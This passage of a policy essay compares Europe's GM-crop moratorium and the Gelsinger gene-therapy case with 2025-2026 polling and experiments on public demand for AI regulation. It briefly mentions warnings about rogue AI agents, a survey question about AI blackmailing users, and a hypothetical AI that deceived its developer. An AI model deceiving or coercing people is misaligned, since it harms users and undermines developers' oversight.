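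2. Early drafts almost exclusively made things easier for companies and researchers. After the revolt over the maize, Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, pushed through a different text, which her personal staff had apparently written. The proposal of February 1998 kept some simpler procedures but added compulsory monitoring, stricter risk assessment and a seven-year limit on each approval.
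3. The European Parliament asked for more at its first reading. It wanted companies to be liable for damage, a ban on GM crops containing genes for antibiotic resistance, and measures to stop modified genes from spreading to other plants.
4. In June 1999 ministers informally agreed on their own version alongside the moratorium. It contained so many new requirements that they decided to replace the directive instead of amending it, and it dropped some of the flexibility the Commission had proposed.
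5. Conservatives gained seats in that month's European elections, and in 2000 Parliament settled for weaker versions of its demands. In the final negotiations it won public registers of where GM crops were growing, and risk assessments that covered long-term and cumulative effects.
6. The EU adopted the new law, Directive 2001/18, in early 2001. It was the first EU directive to incorporate the precautionary principle explicitly, meaning that officials may restrict a product before scientists have settled whether it is dangerous.

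Two further regulations in 2003 required companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and to label them even when no modified DNA remained in the food, as in refined oil. Meat and milk from animals that had eaten GM feed needed no label.

This reversal happened mainly because governments could withhold approvals. Once the moratorium began, chemical and seed companies wanted a new directive quickly because they hoped it would end the moratorium, so they fought only the provisions they disliked most. Industry-minded Commission officials made concessions for the same reason. France then demanded more, refusing to lift the moratorium until there were workable rules on traceability.

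Public anger over GM soy made Directive 90/220 stricter, even though few of the objectors had probably heard of it and von Homeyer found little public debate about its revision. This is an encouraging precedent for advocates of frontier safety rules, which are just as technical. But governments had bargaining power because no company could sell a GM crop in Europe without approval, whereas AI companies can generally release a model without permission.

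### Why the United States did not stop

American farmers planted the same crops without a comparable halt. The federal government had decided in 1986 to regulate biotechnology under existing laws, and in 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat most GM foods like other foods. By 2000 more than half of American soybeans were genetically modified. That year a GM maize called StarLink, which regulators had approved only as animal feed because it might cause allergies in people, turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 food products and StarLink's maker withdrew the maize, but regulators kept approving other GM crops.

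The political scientist David Vogel attributes much of the difference to BSE. In his account, American regulation of health and environmental risks was often stricter than Europe's until the mid-1980s, but a series of failures, above all BSE, then made Europeans more cautious. Tiberghien and Papic think this gives too much weight to one event. They point out that opposition in Denmark, Austria and Germany began before the BSE crisis, and that Europeans later regained trust in beef but not in GM food.

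They also reject the American complaint that Europe was protecting its farmers. The largest European farm organizations mostly supported GM crops, and Europe had its own strong biotechnology industry. American maize sales to the EU fell from $400 million in 1996 to $15 million in 1999, but most of the business went to Argentina and Brazil. European growers' share of the EU's maize imports, counting trade between member states, rose only from 62 percent in 1995 to 68 percent in 2004. A European attachment to traditional food doesn't explain much either, since France was one of the strongest supporters of GM crops until it changed sides.

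Their own explanation is institutional. The Commission, Parliament and member states competed with one another, and people doubted the legitimacy of decisions that national governments had opposed. A small country or a campaign group could therefore find a powerful ally. Opponents in the United States had no ally like Austria or Greece, because no single state could hold up a federal approval.

This explains how opponents could stop approvals, but it explains the timing less well. The EU had much the same institutions in April 1996, when it approved the soybean. Von Homeyer explains the timing more convincingly. He argues that intense public debate would have been unlikely if the BSE crisis had not coincided with the first American shipments, and that Greenpeace was ready to exploit the coincidence. So Vogel is probably right about what made Europeans receptive, and Tiberghien and Papic are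 probably right about why their discontent had such large effects.

Strict rules did not always come with a halt. Under pressure from consumer groups, Japan also adopted tough safety and labeling rules for genetically modified food around 2000, but without disrupting its trade with the United States, and the political debate quieted down.

### Did the rules follow evidence of danger?

Experiments declined during the European moratorium, although it applied only to sales. The EU recorded 264 field trials of GM plants in 1997 and 56 in 2002, according to figures that Tiberghien and Papic reproduce. In France the number fell from 91 in 1996 to 3 in 2002. Companies had less reason to test crops they might never be able to sell, and activists were uprooting test plots. The French government had said that its halt on rapeseed would last until studies showed no environmental risk, but such studies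 were becoming harder to do.

Little evidence supported the fear of GM food. Von Homeyer concedes that environmental groups could hardly offer widely accepted proof of harm. A 2010 European Commission review of more than 130 research projects, covering 25 years, concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones, and the US National Academies found no evidence in 2016 that they were more dangerous to eat. Better scientific advice did not settle the argument. The EU set up an independent food safety authority in 2002, and approvals resumed in 2004, but governments remained so divided that the Commission again had to approve crops without a qualified majority. The distance that national rules required between GM and ordinary maize ranged from 25 meters in the Netherlands to 800 in Hungary and Luxembourg, although these rules were supposed to have a scientific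 basis. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU's delays had broken its trade commitments.

Defenders of the European rules reply that safety was only part of the issue. In a 2001 Eurobarometer survey, about 95 percent of respondents wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food, while 56 percent thought it was dangerous. A person who considers GM food safe may still want a label because they object to patents on living things or don't want a few companies to control the seed supply. Organic farmers can lose the right to sell their harvest as organic because of pollen from a neighbor's GM crop. Animal feeding studies cannot resolve these concerns about consent, control and harm to bystanders.

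The voting record partly supports this reply. Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands objected to the lack of labels in the 1990s and began voting to approve GM crops once the EU required labels. For those three governments, at least, labeling seems to have been a real concern and not a cover for opposing the technology. But the reply justifies labels better than it justifies the moratorium, which denied a choice to anyone who would have bought the new products. Even with labels, shoppers did not always have that choice, because many supermarkets would not stock labeled food.

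### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Disappointment with gene therapy came before fear of it. American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, amid predictions of cures for inherited diseases. By 1995 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, was spending about $200 million a year on the field. That December, a panel of experts that NIH had appointed reported that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients, and criticized researchers for overselling their results. The panel mainly recommended better basic research. Oversight became lighter soon afterward, when NIH gave up its power to approve individual trials in 1997 and left that decision to the FDA.

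Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare liver disorder that prevents the body from getting rid of ammonia. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. He volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested the safety of a possible treatment for babies with a deadly form of the disorder, so he did not expect to benefit. In September 1999, doctors gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

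The FDA found that the researchers had treated him even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. They had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and their consent form did not mention that monkeys had died in a related experiment. James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute, also held shares in a company with a financial interest in the work. NIH then asked other teams that used the same kind of virus about their patients. Those teams sent in 691 reports of serious adverse events, only 39 of which NIH had received before.

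Regulators tried to address these failures. In January 2000 the FDA halted all human trials at Wilson's institute. It then required sponsors of gene therapy trials elsewhere to submit monitoring plans, and it inspected more trials. The government opened the Office for Human Research Protections that June. Wilson later accepted a ban on leading human trials until 2010.

Other laboratories carried on, though some investors left the field. A gene therapy in Paris had cured several children of a severe immune disorder, but in 2002 doctors there found that it had given one of them leukemia. After a second child developed leukemia, the FDA suspended about 30 American trials that used similar viruses, then allowed them to resume case by case. In 2017 it approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness.

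Gene therapy had an identifiable victim and GM crops had none, yet the response to gene therapy was much narrower. Differences between America and Europe cannot fully explain this, because European governments that blocked GM crops allowed gene therapy trials, and in 2012 the EU approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease before the United States had approved any. Patients and their families wanted the treatments to work, whereas hardly any shoppers would have missed GM soy. The failures in Pennsylvania were also specific enough to correct, and the FDA already had the power to stop a trial. It could require an honest consent form for the few volunteers, but there was no similarly simple way to get consent from everyone who ate food containing unlabeled GM soy.

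### Europe's new law on gene-edited plants

After 2001, scientists developed tools that can make small changes to a plant's own genes without adding genes from another species. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that plants produced this way still fell under the GM rules. In 2023 the Commission proposed lighter rules for many of them, and Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on July 16 but will apply only from July 17, 2028. The existing GM rules cover these plants until then.

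The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes the two categories the law creates. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, they will treat the plants like conventional ones, with no GM risk assessment and no GM label on the food, although seeds must carry a label. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorization, tracing and labels. Crops with genes from unrelated species, like those of 1996, stay under the old rules.

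The new law still reflects some of the old objections. At Parliament's request, category 1 excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Those were the traits of the first genetically modified soybeans and maize. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Companies can patent the plants, but the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists safeguards to keep them affordable for farmers.

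The EU's courts have registered challenges to the law from Slovakia and from German organic plant breeders, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops. Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026) reports that Slovakia's government decided to sue in September 2026, and that Prime Minister Robert Fico said he was worried about health and that the law was only about business. In Austria, which voted against the law, the organic farming association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) called it a breach of the precautionary principle and a massive restriction of people's freedom to choose. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austrian producers of GM-free food, objects that most gene-edited products will escape labeling and traceability. These producers have a commercial reason to defend the labeling rules, which helped them build a market.

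By July 2028 the 2001 directive will have been in place for 27 years. It stayed in force after the panic over BSE had passed and after British support for GM food had begun to recover by 2002, and it has no end date for older kinds of GM crops. In 2015 the EU also gave national governments the right to ban the growing of an approved GM crop on their territory, and 17 used it across their whole territory. The American rules on gene therapy were easier to cut back. In 2019 NIH dropped its separate safety reporting for gene therapy trials because researchers were already sending the FDA much the same information.

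## What do people now object to in AI, and what rules do they ask for?

Europeans turned against GM food within about three years, and by 2026 Americans had begun to turn against AI. Pollsters have followed this change closely but rarely ask whether AI has lived up to its promises. The most trustworthy surveys use probability samples, meaning pollsters choose people at random, for example by dialing random phone numbers. Cheaper online surveys usually rely on volunteers, and pollsters then adjust the results to match the population.

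### Two years of improvement, then a cooling

In 2023, 40 percent of Americans told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good. That share fell to 31 percent by 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Now 9 percent think AI does more good than harm, and about half think it does equal amounts of each. Among adults under 30, whose views changed most, the share who see more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 percent in a year, and the share who don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent.

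*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, shows an even larger shift. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. It was 53 percent when Quinnipiac repeated the question for a September release, even though that survey followed a round of warnings about rogue AI agents. Most of the rise therefore seems to have happened before spring 2026.

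Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 online volunteers in July 2026 and found that 46 percent had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, about the same as in late 2024. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 percent. The share of all adults who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent.

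Demand for regulation was already high, and it has grown more slowly than pessimism. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent. In October 2026, 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator, a Democratic-aligned polling project, found that most people in both parties wanted more regulation, as did most frequent users and even most people who love the technology.

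The best evidence on short-term change comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68 percent said so. Annenberg's August report puts the rise at 2.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −2.1 to 7.2 points, so opinion may not have changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise.

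Americans' opposition to having new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same four months, far more than chance would explain, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. Americans did not become noticeably more pessimistic about AI itself.

The highest recent figure comes from the University of Southern California (USC), which surveyed 2,980 adults in October. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78 percent said the same of data centers. Annenberg's 68 percent came from a different panel, so USC's higher figure does not prove that demand grew after the summer. Both the USC and Navigator results came after the White House accord of September 29, and neither suggests that the companies' voluntary promises satisfied many people. No pollster appears to have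 measured the accord's effect by asking the same question shortly before and after it.

### How large is each grievance?

| Grievance | What people said | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-delivery | AI is developing more slowly than they expected | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 8% |
| Harm in use | AI will be bad for privacy and data security over the next ten years | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 69% |
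| Harm in use | AI will be bad for children's safety online over the next ten years | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 61% |
| Costs to bystanders | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | Gallup, 2026 | 79% |
| Costs to bystanders | They oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 61% |
| Alarm at capability | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |

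These percentages can't be used to rank the grievances, because some questions required a stronger view than others. The 38 percent figure for human survival, for example, counts only people who were "very" concerned.

**Under-delivery.** The 8 percent figure is a poor measure of disappointment because Quinnipiac asked about the pace of AI development, not about products. Fifty-one percent said AI was moving faster than they had expected, but some of them may still resent a phone assistant that never got its advertised features. Annenberg's published questions do not cover whether AI has fallen short of expectations, and AP-NORC, Navigator and USC report nothing on the subject. These surveys therefore cannot show how many Americans feel let down in this way.

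A few other survey questions come close. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, and 38 percent chose "skeptical", but that word could describe someone who doubts that AI works or someone who distrusts the companies selling it. Gallup asks whether AI does particular tasks better or worse than people. Americans still tend to say worse, but since 2023 the share saying so has fallen by seven percentage points for driving a car and five for giving medical advice. They now rate AI's performance somewhat higher than they did in 2023, but view its overall effect no more favorably. Poor performance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the cooling, though comparing 2023 with 2026 could miss a disappointing final year.

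People who expect little are also harder to disappoint. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data about AI, describes a project that asked experts and the public to forecast AI's progress. When their forecasts of AI's capabilities differed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. But the public gave AI a better chance than experts did of solving one of the Millennium problems in mathematics by 2030.

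**Harm in use.** Most of the evidence here is about what people expect AI to do. Annenberg asked about its likely effects in 13 areas, and 51 percent expected it to harm the accuracy of online news and information, the fourth most common worry after privacy, children's safety and jobs. Only medical research had more optimists than pessimists. In one of the few poll questions about experience, 28 percent of people told Quinnipiac they had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. Quinnipiac also found that 76 percent thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. That figure barely changed in a year when many more people came to expect harm from AI, so growing distrust of chatbots' answers does not explain the shift.

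People worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent said AI would probably reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78 percent said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers.

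Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of adults opposed a local AI data center. It gave these opponents three possible reasons, and 72 percent of the opponents, or about 47 percent of all adults, chose electricity costs, ahead of water use and noise. Some might not have thought of that reason without the list.

In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using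 AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. Frontier safety rules usually cover both dangers, so advocates don't need to convince everyone that AI will act on its own to harm people.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" may also be worried about jobs. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose first concern was job losses. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and in both cases he was assuming that the technology will work.

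Navigator compared grievances by asking people for their top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first, at 44 percent, followed by the economy and effects on society, at 35 percent each. But the categories combined very different complaints. Safety and security included both scams, which people already suffer, and AI threatening humanity. The economic category included both job losses and an AI stock market bubble, so a worker who thinks AI is good enough to replace her and an investor who thinks it is overhyped would have given the same answer.

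### Which rules do people choose?

When AP-NORC asked adults about goals for government, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These were the two most popular goals, and they need quite different laws. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

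Support is just as high for some rules that apply to frontier AI. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86 percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. This is one of the more informative results because Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but the institute argues for safety rules, and few people would oppose an off switch. Its results were less lopsided for a formal government review of models before wide release, which 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents supported, according to the Miami Herald.

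Many people also say they want a new agency. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favored a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test for models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. But an agency looks less popular when people are offered alternatives. When Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33 percent chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA, and 21 percent each chose AI companies and an international organization. People can accept an agency and still prefer that outside experts do the work, so these results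 are compatible. They suggest that outside audits might win public support more easily than a new agency.

Support for a pause depends even more on which alternatives a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate one on advanced AI until it was proven safe. In September 2026 Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause probably prefer a slowdown. A shift in opinion is unlikely to explain the lower figure, because the public had become more negative about AI between the two polls. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

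A pollster can still get a large majority to support stopping advanced AI by describing a bill that would do so. More than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with the proposal by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until rules are in place, according to a Data for Progress survey reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

Rules about everyday AI are popular too. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent said employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, and fewer than 10 percent would let AI make the final decision about hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent supported a federal ban on AI-generated images and audio in political ads, and 45 percent supported required disclosure. Since people favor nearly every kind of AI rule, these surveys cannot show which rules they would give up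 to get others.

People agree less on who should be in charge. In a May Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, 54 percent said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51 percent said the same of the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). They split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. Yet Americans don't trust the industry or the government very much. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

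### How the United States compares with Europe and Asia

Stanford HAI draws much of its international data from a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran in 30 countries in March and April 2025. In that survey, 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The figures below are from the same question.

| Country | Trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly |
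|---|---|
| United States | 31% |
| Japan | 32% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| France | 42% |
| South Korea | 46% |
| Germany | 49% |
| India | 65% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Singapore | 81% |

Europeans, like Americans, are more nervous and less excited about AI than most of the world. But between 2022 and 2025, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. It remained lower than in parts of Asia.

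Attitudes toward AI vary widely across Asia. Southeast Asians are among the most optimistic people in the world about AI and trust their governments to regulate it. In India, nervousness about AI rose 14 points in a year. The Japanese trust their government on AI almost as little as Americans trust theirs, but more than 60 percent of them expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States, 67 percent expect it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Distrust of government and fear for jobs don't always go together, and Americans are unusual in having so much of both.

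The Ipsos survey came before the American cooling of 2026, so it cannot show whether other countries have cooled as well.

### How much can these polls show?

Small differences in the answer choices can affect poll results on AI as much as they did on nuclear power in 1979. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of Americans opposed a local data center. Annenberg found 49 percent at about the same time, but it let people say they neither supported nor opposed one, and 30 percent did. Among people who took a side, opposition was about 73 percent in Quinnipiac's survey and 70 percent in Annenberg's, so the results differ mainly in how they count people with no firm view.

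Measured demand for regulation can also be lower when people can easily decline to answer. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, 41 percent said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27 percent said it would go too far, but about a third were not sure, according to Stanford HAI. In Annenberg's surveys, which asked about what government had already done, only 1 percent were unsure. Many people may be inventing an answer to be polite. In the Rutgers study, people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48 percent on average, roughly what random guessing would produce.

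People also tend to agree with any safeguard they are asked about. Ninety-one percent told Quinnipiac that "guardrails" for AI were important, but that word could mean anything from a warning label to a ban. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a better method, in which people read a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before they answer. The university reports that when the program asked about a treaty banning weapons that choose and fire on targets autonomously, 60 to 64 percent found the arguments against it convincing and 74 to 81 percent found the arguments for it convincing. Many people evidently found both sides convincing. Even so, 74 percent ended up in favor, as the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also reports. This is some evidence that people can still support AI rules after considering the objections,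 at least when the rules concern autonomous weapons.

Results for small groups need particular care. Annenberg's first report on its spring survey put the share of independents who wanted more regulation at 72 percent, but a later report on the same interviews put it at 61 percent. The first report counted 115 independents, and the second counted 162 because it included people who had not named a party. With 115 people, the margin of error is about 11 points after allowing for the survey's weighting, so both figures are too rough to support a claim about what independents think.

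Campaign groups pay for many AI polls, and they can choose the questions, their order and which results to publicize. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) lists a question about AI developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users just before one on whether companies should have to prove their systems safe. If respondents heard the questions in that order, they had weapons and blackmail in mind when they reached the policy question.

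A group can also exaggerate the results of sound polls that others conducted. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, mixes surveys by Gallup and Quinnipiac with others that campaigners commissioned, and gives no sample sizes. It begins by asserting that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI’s development and deployment". But one of its examples is a Fox News survey, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI over rapid advancement. Wanting companies to develop AI carefully is different from opposing its development.

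Companies' polls deserve the same suspicion. In a survey reproduced by Stanford HAI, Ipsos and Google asked whether it was more important to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. Americans chose advancing science and medicine by 53 to 44 percent. When Fox News asked voters in May whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first, 80 percent chose the public interest.

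## Does being let down by AI make people want more regulation?

Most Americans want more AI regulation, and they became more pessimistic about AI in 2026, but the polls don't show that one caused the other. Someone who has long distrusted technology companies may notice every mistake a chatbot makes and also want strict laws, but might have wanted the same laws even if the chatbot had worked perfectly.

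Two kinds of study could show whether being let down by AI changes people's support for regulation. Researchers could survey the same people twice, ask whether an AI product had failed them in between, and compare changes in opinion between those who said yes and those who said no. Or they could run an experiment that randomly assigns some participants to learn about a failure, so that the groups are otherwise alike. To test the effect of under-delivery, researchers would have to tell participants that a product did less than its makers promised, without suggesting that it hurt anyone. Each existing study falls short of these designs in some way.

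### Opinion before and after

Annenberg's spring and summer 2026 surveys came close to the two-survey design. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. But Annenberg did not ask whether an AI product had let people down between the two surveys, so even a clear rise would not have shown why their views changed.

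*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared Swiss opinion before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The study surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in summer 2023. Both groups considered seven decisions an AI might make, such as setting an insurance premium, choosing applicants to interview or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 percent, and the share saying that only a human should decide, without any help from AI, from 18 to 26 percent.

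Disappointment is not the obvious explanation. ChatGPT became famous because it could do more than people expected of a chatbot, and only 45 percent of the second sample had ever tried it. Fear of superhuman machines probably does not explain much either, because Baumann and colleagues told respondents to think of existing systems and their obvious successors, not robots in films. They suspect that news reports about made-up answers and biased results made people more skeptical, but they did not test this. They also measured what people would accept, not what people want the law to forbid, and someone can refuse to let software decide on parole without wanting a new law about it.

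### Do satisfied users want rules too?

If people who like AI also want it regulated, disappointment is not needed to explain the demand. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63 percent of frequent users said the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two groups disagreed far more about AI itself. Among non-users, 54 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 9 percent expected a positive one, while frequent users were evenly split, at 29 percent each. In Navigator's October poll, even most people who said they loved AI wanted more regulation.

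Frequent use is only a rough sign of satisfaction. Some employers require it, and people whom AI badly disappointed may have stopped using it and now count as non-users. But if many non-users are disappointed, it is striking that non-users want regulation about as much as everyone else.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found a similar pattern in a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict which others. Believing that AI would make everyday life easier was the best predictor of whether someone saw AI as an opportunity or a risk. But that belief had no measurable influence on support for legal requirements for AI, which about 90 percent of respondents favored.

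The best predictor of support for legal requirements was a person's opinion of the EU's AI regulation, which was still a proposal at the time. It scored 32.9 percent on the study's index of influence, compared with 13.4 percent for the party a person intended to vote for. Most of the difference in support came from the minority who thought the EU's rules were too strict, of whom only 73 percent wanted legal requirements. Support was 93 percent among people who called the rules not strict enough and 92 percent among those who called them appropriate, so the detailed results do not support the idea that people want laws because they find the current ones inadequate.

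### Perceived risk and the choice of rules

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each participant saw pairs of invented proposals for AI regulation and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

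People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The proposals' other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, thought its effects on society were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. In China the preference was too weak to be statistically significant.

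The study randomized what was in each proposal, so the 12-point difference is good evidence that people care about the goal of a rule. It did not randomize who saw AI as risky, so fear might make people favor safety, or the same cautious temperament might produce both. Lundgren and Tallberg think that such preferences rest partly on experience and will change as people encounter AI's effects, but they measured perceptions, not experiences. An unpredictable effect on society is also different from an unreliable product.

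The study found no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. This counts against the idea that disappointed customers turn to regulation because they have lost faith in the companies. Political ideology and trust in government had no significant relationship with support either, but people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulation. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results may not apply to testing frontier models.

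### What happens when people see AI fail?

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, who were told about mistakes in government services, some made by AI and some by people. An AI system's failure damaged participants' view of other AI systems more than an official's failure damaged their view of other officials.

Some failures probably damage people's opinion of AI more than others. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports experiments in which people treated an AI's failure at something humans find easy as strong evidence that it performs badly in general, even though one doesn't imply the other. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may conclude that it can't do mathematics. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) similarly argues that people may take one AI's immoral act as a sign that all AIs are comparably immoral.

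These experiments measured opinions of AI, not support for laws, and those opinions could either raise or lower support for regulation. A voter who generalizes from an AI's false accusation of fraud may want to keep AI out of the welfare office. The same voter may also decide that software this bad could never help anyone build a weapon, and so see no reason to test whether it can. If people generalize from misconduct as well as from incompetence, a story about an AI that deceived its developer could make every company's models look dangerous, including those with no record of deception.

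### Does hype reduce the demand for rules?

The experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) exposed some people to hype about AI. No experiment covered here did the reverse and told people that AI is overhyped. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement from an invented politician promising that AI and automation would bring higher productivity and new jobs. Others read that these technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, read a balanced statement, or read nothing.

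Among people who read neither statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. So promises about AI can slightly weaken the demand for rules, at least while people believe them. Demand may not rise by the same amount when a promise fails, because the failure may also persuade people that their jobs are safe.

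When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found any differences between the groups. The pessimistic statement had changed what people agreed with, but it had no measurable effect on their willingness to act politically. Almost 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one of three online petitions about AI, but only about 3 percent did.

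Seeing a capable AI may affect people's views on regulation differently from being let down by one. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. These workers saw an AI that worked and might leave them worse off.

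### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from biased software, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, in the first half of 2024. Participants read five news items about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

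The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this did not recur in the larger third experiment.

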